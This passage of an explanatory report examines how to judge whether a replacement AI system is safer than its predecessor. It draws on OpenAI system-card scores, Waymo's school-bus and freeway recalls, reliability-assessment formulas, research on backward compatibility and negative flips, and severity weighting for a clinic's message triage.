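| Self-harm | 0.917 | 0.945 |
| Gore | 0.800 | 0.708 |
| Sexual content | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.938 | 0.973 |

Three scores fell, but OpenAI describes the new models as similar to earlier ones except on gore, where the share of unsafe responses rose from 20% to 29%. OpenAI also says it further restricts gore and sexual content for users it believes may be under 18.

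All the gore scores in the card are consistent with a set of 65 prompts. If the set was that size, unsafe responses rose from 13 to 19. That increase would be statistically significant if Sol failed on six prompts that its predecessor handled safely and corrected none of its predecessor's failures, but not if it failed on seven and corrected one. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored even lower, at 0.600 and 0.585, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

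OpenAI also compared the two models in a deployment simulation. It tested each category for significance at the 10% level and did not correct for the number of categories. This is sensible for a safety check because it catches more real harm, though it also raises some false alarms. The two significant changes were a roughly 40% fall in unsafe responses about mental health and a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. OpenAI accepted the increase because the rate was still low and the model met its safety bar, so in effect it judged this category by an absolute standard rather than against the old model.

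For the other categories, finding no significant change doesn't show that the new model is no worse. OpenAI similarly describes a lower score on hateful image prompts as "not statistically significant" in its card for GPT-6 Astra. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI said it would investigate further if it saw "more substantial deterioration" in the categories most relevant to safety. If OpenAI published a margin for each category before the test, readers could judge what counts as substantial.

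Scores from different system cards aren't a safe basis for comparison either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a score of 0.979 for GPT-5.5 on violent wrongdoing. The July card reports 0.940 for the same model, a drop several times larger than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Sol. OpenAI warns that its models, test data and grading methods change over time, so anyone comparing two models should rerun both under the same conditions.

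The April card also shows why someone should read the cases behind a bad score. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. But a company that investigates only the scores that fell will remove scoring mistakes that hurt the new model and leave those that help it. So the clinic's doctor should check the 210 messages that the new system appears to have corrected as carefully as the 90 it appears to have got wrong.

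## What a safety record shows and what it leaves out

The clinic's comparison uses 10,000 messages that testers chose and labelled. A system in use also builds up a record of reported accidents, complaints and near misses. That record usually covers far more cases than any test, but it contains only what someone noticed, and companies often summarise it as a single rate of harm. In 2025, an update to Waymo's driverless taxis caused a dangerous fault that such a rate could not show.

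### An update that drove past school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers must generally wait until it has finished. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that sometimes made its cars drive on too soon. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, published Waymo's explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and as a result it sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

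The feature had not caused this behaviour with the old predictions. The fault arose from how another part of the software used the predictions, so a team that tested only the prediction method could have found the method more accurate than before and still missed the fault.

Most of the fleet was running the release by mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring recorded the event, but nobody issued a ticket. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, outside its usual release schedule. In December, its safety board reviewed the problem, along with figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction.

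NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a news report of a Waymo car driving round a bus as children got off. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children took the bus. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply. According to The Robot Report, five of the 19 passes came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, and in one case a student was still in the road. Waymo declined to suspend its service and said its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

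When it announced the recall, Waymo also said that it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That can be true even though its cars were endangering children. Waymo told NHTSA that the fault had caused no collisions, so it did not affect the crash count. The fault did lead to 12 citations. NHTSA estimated at the time that the fleet drove two million miles a week, which comes to about 18 million miles between mid-September and the end of the correction, or two citations for every three million miles. A rate that low would attract little attention unless someone asked what the citations were for.

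### After the correction

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Five human drivers passed the same bus, and no one crashed.

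The August fault made the software start moving a stopped car again on its own. In January, a person gave the car a wrong answer, which correcting the software's priorities could not have prevented. A regulator can therefore count illegal passes to learn how often children are exposed to the danger, but has to read the individual cases to learn what needs repair.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the little-known blog Bot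 Mutiny, reports that the number of incidents is confidential and points out that opening an inquiry isn't a finding that the correction failed.

Neither side's evidence is as strong as it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and the inquiry opened nearly a year afterwards. Because the later period was much longer, it could still have produced more incidents than the earlier one even if the correction had prevented two in every three, and even allowing for school holidays. But the behaviour clearly didn't stop. Waymo's figure counts only violations that someone saw and ticketed, and nobody issued a ticket for the first known event. Schools were also closed for part of the time since March.

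### Floods, roadworks and closed lanes

Waymo filed at least four more recalls in 2026. Only one followed a collision that the company reported.

| Recall | What the cars did | Collisions Waymo reported | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | None | Software update, completed before the recall |
| May 2026 | Slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | None listed | Limits on when and where the cars drive, with a permanent fix to follow |
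| June 2026 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | None listed | Software update and better information about planned closures |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | None | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| November 2026 | Responded wrongly to people directing traffic by hand | One | Software update, completed before the recall |

The flood recall began when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo restricted its service the same day.

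The freeway problems took longer to contain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how the cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either not recognised the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

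On 5 November, three more cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into places where people were working (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

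The DMV had objected to how the cars behaved, and Waymo defended their behavior by its outcomes, replying that the construction zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. Rivers notes that Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. An independent analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

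Unlike the school-bus recall, the recalls over floods and construction zones cover software going back to March 2022, so no recent update had introduced the faults. But Waymo only began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and a fault in handling freeway roadworks is unlikely to appear on city streets. An old system may have a clean record only because it hasn't yet been used in the situations where it fails.

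### Why totals can miss a new fault

A crash total includes a dangerous act only if it causes a crash. Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 illegal passes, with no reported collision. Even if each pass had carried a 2% chance of hitting a child, which would be a very high risk, there would have been a 60% chance that none of the 25 would hit a child. Twenty-five passes without a collision are good evidence only against a risk above about 11% per pass.

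The total can also include events that reveal no fault in the system. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating, and a careful human driver might have hit the child too. A crash total includes this event either way, but it leaves out all 25 bus-passing incidents.

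The clinic faces the same difficulty if it relies on its log of patients who came to harm. Many patients whose urgent messages went unread would phone the clinic or go to hospital anyway. To learn how often the software fails, the clinic has to count missed messages, whether or not anyone was hurt.

Changes in the kind of work a system does can also hide a fault. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a fleet that moves on to freeways can improve its overall rate without driving any better. Here is an invented example in which the new software is worse on both kinds of road:

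| | Old software | New software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injury crashes per million miles, city streets | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, freeways | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Share of miles driven on freeways | 10% | 40% |
| Injury crashes per million miles, overall | 1.85 | 1.56 |

The overall rate falls by 16%, even though the new software is 10% worse in the city and 20% worse on freeways. Testers avoid this problem by running both systems on the same cases, but service records almost always come from different periods. An analyst can correct for different shares of freeway miles by comparing the two systems on each kind of road and applying the same share to both, but this method works only for differences that someone recorded.

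A fleet's overall safety record can improve while its record for a small group gets worse. Suppose that in one year a fleet has 70 crashes that injure people in cars and 10 that injure pedestrians. After an update, it has 58 and 14 over the same mileage. Total injury crashes have fallen by 10%, from 80 to 72, but crashes that injure pedestrians have risen by 40%. Breaking the total down by group helps only if the groups are narrow enough. Waymo's twelvefold advantage applies to pedestrians in general, and children getting off school buses are a small share of them.

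Even a correct breakdown may leave too few events to distinguish a real change from chance. If a fleet averages 80 injury crashes a year, the count will typically vary by about √80, or nine, from year to year, so anything from about 62 to 98 would be unsurprising. If an update causes two additional crashes a year by driving past school buses, the expected count rises to 82, which is well within ordinary variation. If the fleet had 80 crashes in the year before the update, the rise would be statistically significant only if there were at least about 107 in the year after. To have an even chance of detecting an increase of two a year from the totals alone, the company would have to run each version for about 156 years.

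Counting the new kind of crash separately doesn't produce a statistically significant difference either. If the old software had no crashes beside school buses in a year and the new software has two, equally good systems would produce a split that uneven half the time. Investigators can instead read the logs of both crashes, find that the software made the same mistake each time, and reproduce it in a simulator. Waymo identified the school-bus fault about a month after the first known event by investigating why the cars had driven on.

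NHTSA's questions to Waymo suggest what an organisation should record to make such investigations possible. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator asked which software version each car was running when it passed a bus, whether a remote worker was involved, and how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without the number of encounters, nobody can tell whether 25 illegal passes were a common failure or a rare one. They would be 2.5% of 1,000 encounters but only 0.025% of 100,000. The clinic could likewise record its software version with every message, and report missed urgent messages as a share of urgent messages rather than of all messages.

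### What totals can establish

Totals are good evidence of large differences in overall harm. Suppose the fleet had 80 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 400. Allowing for chance in the fleet's count, its crash rate is between 75% and 84% lower. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, but an unfair comparison could, for example if the human drivers had driven in worse weather or on more dangerous roads. If Waymo's comparisons are fair, its cars prevent many injuries even with the school-bus fault.

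A total also includes harm from causes that nobody has thought of, which a list of error types would miss. An unknown fault that caused many crashes would raise the total, as long as people reported them. A falling crash rate is therefore reassuring about common, harmful faults, but much less so about faults that are rare or have so far been harmless.

Totals can keep a regulator from overreacting to a single vivid failure. Passengers who can't take a driverless taxi on the freeway may travel with a human driver instead, and if human drivers crash much more often there, a ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. To judge this, California's DMV would need crash rates for freeway driving alone and an estimate of the danger to construction workers. But it had reason to act before a worker was hit. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*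 that Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones again after the company took corrective action for earlier incidents.

Whether the August release should have replaced its predecessor is a separate question. If the release had prevented many ordinary crashes, the company might have been right to keep those improvements, but it could still have removed the school-bus fault.

### How much of the old record carries over

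Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that caused the school-bus fault. The system drove those miles with earlier software, so they provide no direct evidence about the new prediction method. A company that has run a good system for years will still feel that the system's successor deserves some of the same trust.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much trust in the new system is justified. They consider systems that must respond correctly when needed, such as software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a sensor detects danger. The old system has a probability *p* of failing each time it is needed, and an assessor has confidence *c* that the new system's failure probability is no higher. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the FDA's substantial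 equivalence and the French GAME principle both involve this kind of belief, which no one seems to have defined statistically.

If the assessor's belief is correct, the new system's failure probability is at most *p*. If it is wrong, all the assessor knows is that the new system is worse than the old one, and in the worst case it fails every time. Weighting these two possibilities by the assessor's confidence gives:

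worst-case expected failure probability = c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 times, so *p* is 0.001, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The new system's worst-case failure probability is then 1 − 0.999 × 0.9 = 0.1009, or about 10%. That is roughly 100 times the old system's rate, and almost all of it comes from the assessor's 10% doubt. The old record and 90% confidence aren't enough to justify claiming a lower figure, but this doesn't mean that the new system will probably fail one time in ten.

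Even if the assessor is completely certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, its worst-case rate is still 0.1%, the same as the old system's. The assessor can't claim an improvement, because the two rates could be equal.

In practice, the assessor will also be unsure of the old system's failure probability. If she is only 99% sure that it is at most 0.001, the worst case rises to 11.1%. The two doubts may apply in different circumstances, so a cautious assessor has to add them.

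The formula also shows why the clinic can't use the old system's record to predict whether the new one will invent symptoms. The old system never invented any, so *p* is zero. But the new system writes its own reasons, so the clinic has no grounds for believing that it will be as good, and *c* is zero too. The worst case is then 1, whatever the value of *p*. Only tests of the new system can show how often it invents symptoms.

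### What failure-free tests add

The assumption that the new system might fail every time is extreme, and a few tests are enough to rule it out. Littlewood and colleagues calculated the worst-case expected failure probability after the new system had passed different numbers of tests. The tests must be a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use. As before, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.1%. The table shows the results, with the first row calculated from their formula.

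| Tests passed without failure | 90% confident the new system is no worse | 99% confident | Certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

Ten passed tests cut the worst case from 11.1% to about 0.5%. A system that always fails would have failed the first test, so the most worrying possibility is now a system that fails about one time in ten, which would still pass all ten tests about a third of the time.

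After 1,000 tests, the worst-case failure rate is close to 0.1%, and further testing hardly changes it. The assessor believes that the new system is no worse than the old one and that the old one fails at most once in 1,000 times, but the new system could still fail exactly that often. This method therefore can't support a claimed failure rate below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, unless the assessor knows more about the old system.

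She could have reason to think the old system might be perfect, as engineers sometimes do with simple safety software they have checked thoroughly. If she gives this a 50% chance and is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, 10,000 tests without an error bring the worst case down to 0.0037%. That argument is hard to make for AI systems like the clinic's, whose old software made 360 errors in a single test.

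The clinic can measure common errors directly in both systems, so the old record is more useful for failures too rare to appear in a test. Suppose the old software has processed 300,000 messages without losing one. The clinic is 95% sure that it loses no more than one in 100,000, and 90% confident that the new software is no worse. The new software then processes 10,000 test messages without losing any. That test alone could only rule out a loss rate above about three in 10,000. Littlewood and colleagues' method gives a worst-case expected rate of about 1.6 in 100,000. If the clinic were only 50% confident that the new software is no worse, that rate would be about four in 100,000.

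### Why the old record is too optimistic as a starting point

The clinic could start with a prior, a belief that it updates as test results arrive, instead of working out a worst case. It would take everything it believes about the old system's failure probability and assume the same about the new system. Littlewood and colleagues show that borrowing the old system's prior can be too optimistic, even when the clinic is certain that the new system is no worse and gives it no credit for any improvement.

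Suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail 1% of the time, and the new system starts with the same odds. If the new system then passes 1,000 tests without a failure, it is almost certainly perfect, because a system that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 0.004% chance of passing them all. The new system's expected failure probability falls below one in a million.

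Suppose the new system fails only 0.1% of the time wherever the old one would have failed 1% of the time, so it is never worse and may be ten times better. But a system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the same clean result no longer rules out an imperfect system. The expected failure probability is now about 2.7 in 10,000, hundreds of times higher than with the borrowed prior.

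The tests would have exposed the original bad system, but they can easily miss the mediocre one that the improvement produced. An assessor who reuses the old prior will therefore read too much into the clean results.

The effect is smaller in one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples. The old system's failure probability is uncertain but averages about one in 1,000, and the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the new system's failure probability is 5.0 in 10,000 in the worst case and 4.7 in 10,000 under the borrowed prior. After 10,000 tests, the figures are 1.4 and 0.8 in 10,000. After 100,000, they are 0.26 and 0.09 in 10,000, so the borrowed prior makes the new system look almost three times as reliable as the assessor can safely claim.

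These calculations assume that both systems do the same job under the same conditions and that the assessor has a good reason for her confidence. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of engineers who fix known bugs without adding new ones. Retraining a neural network, however, can change the output on any case, including those the old system handled well. The clinic has better grounds for confidence in parts of the software that haven't changed. If the vendor kept the program that receives messages and replaced only the model that sorts them, the old record of never losing a message is still good evidence. But the clinic has to check that the unchanged part receives the same inputs as before. The feature that moved Waymo's cars out of the way of buses was in the earlier software too, and it became dangerous when the predictions it relied on changed.

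## When people and software have adapted to the old errors

People come to rely on how their software behaves, just as Waymo's bus feature relied on the old predictions. Suppose the clinic's nurses have learned that the old system often misses patients who describe a serious symptom in everyday words, such as "my chest feels funny", so they skim the routine queue for messages like that. The new system handles everyday words well, but it sometimes misses a serious symptom mentioned at the end of a long message about a prescription. Nurses who keep skimming for symptoms described in everyday words will rarely catch those messages.

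The nurses can't reliably guess where the new errors will be, either. Sheng and Lu found that an old language model's low confidence only partly explained which of its correct answers its successor would get wrong, and explained less on harder tasks. In one case, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one answered "howler monkey".

### An experiment with an updated assistant

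Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this problem in an online game. Paid workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from a simulated assistant called Marvin. A worker who accepted Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A worker who didn't trust the advice could get the correct answer another way but earned nothing for that object. Workers couldn't learn to judge the objects on their own, because the researchers had assigned the answers at random. But Marvin erred on objects with a particular combination of visible features, such as blue squares, and workers could discover the combination because they saw the result of every decision.

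Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 objects, and the researchers then raised this to 85%. In one group, the updated Marvin failed only on some of the objects it had previously got wrong, such as small blue squares. In another, it began to fail on some objects it had previously got right. Workers in the second group then scored lower than workers who had kept the less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the new pattern of errors. Updates that added no new errors improved the scores.

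The payments made this result more likely. For a worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin, the update raised earnings by only 0.2 cents per object, from 3.2 to 3.4, while wrongly trusting Marvin once cost 16 cents. A worker who had learned nothing and accepted everything would have gained a full cent per object. New errors matter less when mistakes do little harm or users have few habits to unlearn. But the workers saw every mistake immediately. A nurse might hear about a missed message days later or never, and would take much longer to notice that the system was making different errors.

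There is still little evidence about how people adapt to new versions of language models. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that users who have seen an AI system do well may keep their high expectations even when the next task is quite different.

Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score to measure how well an update preserves what users have learned. The score is the share of the old system's correct cases that the new one also gets right. The clinic's score is 99.1%, but scores can be much lower. The researchers trained programs to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The new versions predicted better every time, but they kept only 40% to 76% of the old ones' correct answers. Training on 25 times as much data is a bigger change than most updates involve.

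The score gives every new error the same weight, but an error does less harm where users already check the output. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility for a particular user, which counts only the cases where that user trusted the old system. Of the clinic's 90 negative flips, 45 are false alarms, which a nurse will recognise on opening the message. The other 45 consist of 25 missed urgent messages and 20 invented symptoms, and whether anyone catches those depends on what the nurses check.

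### How many missed messages the nurses catch

The catch rate is the share of missed urgent messages that a nurse notices in time. The misses that reach patients are then:

uncaught misses = missed urgent messages × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the nurses catch half of the old system's misses but only a fifth of the new one's.

| | Missed | Catch rate | Caught | Uncaught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
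| Old system | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| New system, nurses unprepared | 40 | 20% | 8 | 32 |
| New system, break-even | 40 | 25% | 10 | 30 |
| New system, nurses fully adapted | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |

The new system misses 20 fewer urgent messages than the old one, yet two more of its misses go uncaught. That increase could easily be due to chance, but the benefit expected from fewer misses has disappeared.

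Old habits would produce a catch rate of a fifth. Both systems miss the same 15 messages. If the nurses still catch half of those, that accounts for seven or eight of the eight they catch, so they catch almost none of the 25 that only the new system misses. To break even, they would need to find only two or three of those 25.

The clinic compares how many urgent messages each system misses before any nurse steps in, so the new system would pass its standard. The clinic should apply the same limit to the misses that nurses don't catch.

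### Preparing the nurses

Telling the nurses that the software has changed may not help. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites earlier research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and a finding that just announcing an update can help restore trust after failures. Telling nurses that the new system makes a third fewer errors could therefore lead them to check less, without showing them where to look for the new ones.

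Solomon and colleagues tested a better way to explain a change. They had people coach a character in a simple computer game and analysed results from 280 of them. After each round of corrections, the software proposed a new strategy for the character, which was sometimes worse than the old one. Most participants watched the two strategies side by side and chose which to keep. When the new strategy was worse overall, participants chose correctly 42.0% of the time if they watched both strategies in the scene they had just corrected, and 72.7% of the time if they watched them in the scene where the results differed most. The researchers had warned everyone that updates could make things worse, but this general warning was not enough.

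The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had been shown, so the clinic shouldn't judge its training by asking nurses whether they liked it. The experiment is a limited guide for clinics because the participants were playing a game and had to choose the better strategy, not predict where it would fail.

The clinic can show nurses some of the 25 messages that only the new system missed, explain what they have in common, and add a check for long prescription requests. It can also tell nurses which old checks now find fewer errors. The new system catches 45 of the 60 messages the old one missed, which frees some of the nurses' time, but they can't drop the old checks completely because it still misses the other 15.

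All this depends on knowing when the software changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that providers may update a language model without notice, and recommends using a fixed version where the provider allows it.

### Measuring the catch rate before release

The clinic can measure the catch rate by rehearsing with a copy of the routine queue:

1. Collect urgent messages that each system missed. Leave out any the nurses will see in training.
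2. Mix them with ordinary routine messages and have nurses work through the queue at their normal speed.
3. Count a catch only if the nurse flags the message soon enough to prevent harm, for example within an hour of its arrival.
4. Train some nurses first and leave others unprepared. The difference between their catch rates shows how much the training helps.

*What Lies Beneath?* (2023) used similar designs to study a tool for matching faces in photographs. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the face-recognition model without users' knowledge. In a later trial on a working website, users could switch between the old and new models.

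The proportion of missed urgent messages in the rehearsal affects how many of them nurses catch. With the new system, only about one message in 234 in the routine queue would be a missed urgent one. If the rehearsal contained one in ten, nurses would soon read everything carefully and catch more than they would in real work. A rehearsal with the realistic proportion would take too long to read, so the clinic could use one in 50 for both systems. Both catch rates would probably still be higher than in real work, but the clinic could see which system's misses were harder to catch.

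Forty missed messages are too few for this test. If nurses caught eight of 40, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 36%, which includes the break-even rate of 25%. The clinic would need about 250 missed messages to measure a rate of 20% to within five percentage points. The new system misses 8% of urgent messages, so the clinic could find that many by running it on roughly 3,100 past urgent messages. Showing the same 40 messages to more nurses would average out differences between nurses, but the clinic still wouldn't know how often nurses catch other missed messages.

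### Software built around old habits

Other programs can depend on the old system too. Suppose the clinic's message viewer highlights the old system's reason in the patient's text, which is easy because the reason is copied exactly from that text. The new system writes its own sentence, so the viewer finds no match and highlights nothing. Nurses lose a quick way to check the reasons, which have also become less reliable. Neither the negative flip rate nor the compatibility score would show this problem, because it can occur even when the new system's marks and reasons are all correct.

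*When the Model Retires* found that connected software failed silently in 14 of 180 confirmed moves between language models. When the old model stopped responding, the software replaced the error with an apology, an empty result or made-up output, so nobody noticed the failure. One dog-breed identification program answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Changing the model's name didn't always restore service, because some new models rejected settings that the old ones had accepted.

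The instructions that developers write for a language model also come to fit that model. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) changed the model but kept the instructions the same. The models graded how well passages answered search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. On one test collection, whether GPT-5 Mini matched human graders more or less often than GPT-4o Mini depended on the instructions. Exact agreement fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under another.

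Even successful updates introduced some new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human graders more often than version 3.1, but it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that the older version had graded correctly. Yu and colleagues attribute errors like these to problems such as reading the criteria too strictly or matching keywords superficially.

A team that tests a new model only with the old instructions may reject a good replacement. It should revise the instructions and test again on fresh cases, which can take time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first move to a new model, though a structured procedure later cut this to a couple of weeks.

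### Training a new system to keep old answers

Developers can also train the new system to make fewer negative flips. Bansal and colleagues increased the penalty for an error whenever the old system had got that case right. They could make an update somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more. When Yan and colleagues tried the same kind of penalty on image classifiers, negative flips fell only from 6.44% to 5.72% on one set of images and rose from 7.77% to 11.07% on another.

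Yan and colleagues had more success with a method they call focal distillation. The new network learns to imitate the old one's scores for every label, with extra weight on images the old one classified correctly. They also combined the outputs of several networks, which reduced negative flips to 1.70% but made the system about 16 times as large.

Adding categories to a classifier can also cause negative flips, because the new categories compete with the old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores during training, so the network must learn to score the correct old category above them by a wider margin. Much of that margin remains when the developers remove the bonus. The bonus alone reduced negative flips from 9.15% to 7.71%, but raised the overall error rate from 32.88% to 34.13%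 because the network learned the new categories less well. The researchers corrected this by also training the network to imitate both the old model and a second new model, which they had to train separately in the ordinary way.

*MUSCLE* applies a similar idea to language models by training a small add-on to the new model. The model being trained learns to imitate the ordinary new model where it predicts the next word correctly, and the old model where it doesn't.

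| Method and test | Negative flips, ordinary update | Negative flips, with method | Errors, ordinary update | Errors, with method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focal distillation, images | 6.44% | 2.35% | 30.29% | 30.47% |
| Margin-preserving training, images | 9.15% | 6.09% | 32.88% | 32.76% |
| *MUSCLE*, Llama 1 to 2, everyday language | 10.27% | 6.10% | 27.09% | 20.47% |
| *MUSCLE*, Phi 1 to 1.5, school maths | 2.01% | 1.97% | 69.98% | 73.01% |

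The large accuracy gain in the third row may come partly from the add-on's extra training and from combining what two models had learned. In the last row, the old model solved only 3.4% of the maths problems, so it offered little worth imitating. The method raised the error rate by three percentage points and prevented almost no negative flips.

*MUSCLE* also reports negative flip rates of more than 60% for some updates, but the highest rates come from summaries, where even a slight fall in a word-overlap score counts as a negative flip. If two models write equally good summaries in different words, about half of the new ones will score lower by chance. On multiple-choice questions and maths, the rates were between 2% and 12%.

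### The case against preserving old behaviour

A system that imitates its predecessor may also inherit its mistakes. *MUSCLE* does this deliberately, arguing that users may have learned to cope with the old mistakes and would find new ones more confusing. But if the clinic's old system often missed urgent messages from patients writing in a second language, its successor could learn to miss them too. *MUSCLE* acknowledges that bias could carry over but does not test for it.

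Suppose the vendor offers the clinic a more compatible version that misses 50 urgent messages instead of 40, all of the kinds the nurses already look for. If the nurses catch half, 25 go uncaught, compared with 32 for the ordinary new system. But if training helps the nurses catch half of the ordinary new system's misses too, only 20 of those go uncaught, and the compatible version becomes the worse choice.

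Nurses can learn new habits, and new hires have none to unlearn, but an error in the software stays until someone removes it. A clinic with a dozen nurses should therefore usually choose the more accurate system and train them. A vendor serving 200 clinics has more reason to preserve the old behaviour, because it can't know what every nurse checks or which programs depend on the system's output.

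## Weighing unlike errors against each other

The clinic's new system misses 20 fewer urgent messages than the old one and raises 120 fewer false alarms, but it invents 20 symptoms. To decide whether this trade-off is worthwhile, the clinic has to compare errors that harm people in different ways. It can give each error type a severity weight, a number for how bad one such error is relative to errors of other types, and then add up each system's weighted errors.

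### When no weights are needed

If one system is no worse than the other on any error type and better on at least one, it is the better choice however the errors are weighted. If the new system had invented no symptoms, the clinic could have preferred it without deciding how bad a missed message is. For the same reason, nurses sorting by hand would beat the new system if the clinic ignored the cost of their hours.

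Ranking the errors by severity can also be enough. The new system misses 20 fewer urgent messages but invents 20 more symptoms, and it raises 120 fewer false alarms. Anyone who thinks an invented symptom is no worse than a missed urgent message should prefer the new system on these results, without assigning a number to either error. But this works only because the counts of missed messages and invented symptoms change by the same amount. The test is also compatible with as many as 31 invented symptoms, in which case a ranking would not be enough.

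### Expected cost and break-even cost

When each system is better on some error types, the clinic can compare their expected costs:

expected cost = sum of (rate of each error type × its severity weight) + running costs + switching costs − benefits

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, recommends the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. In his example, from a Google patent, a car is waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light and could change lanes for a better view. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so it adds 1 to the total risk of moving. Losing the camera's current view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, so it also adds 1. In this illustrative example, a common nuisance can count as much as a rare disaster. Goodall likes the method partly because investigators can trace a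 bad decision back to the numbers and correct them.

Suppose the clinic counts a false alarm, which takes three minutes of a nurse's time, as 1, and a missed urgent message as 50. If *w* is the cost of an invented symptom, the expected costs per 10,000 messages are:

old system = 60 × 50 + 300 × 1 = 3,300

new system = 40 × 50 + 180 × 1 + 20 × w = 2,180 + 20w

The break-even cost is the value of *w* at which the two systems come out equal:

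break-even cost = (3,300 − 2,180) ÷ 20 = 56

The clinic should prefer the new system if an invented symptom is less bad than 56 false alarms, which take up nearly three hours of a nurse's time. It can make this comparison without working out exactly how bad an invented symptom is.

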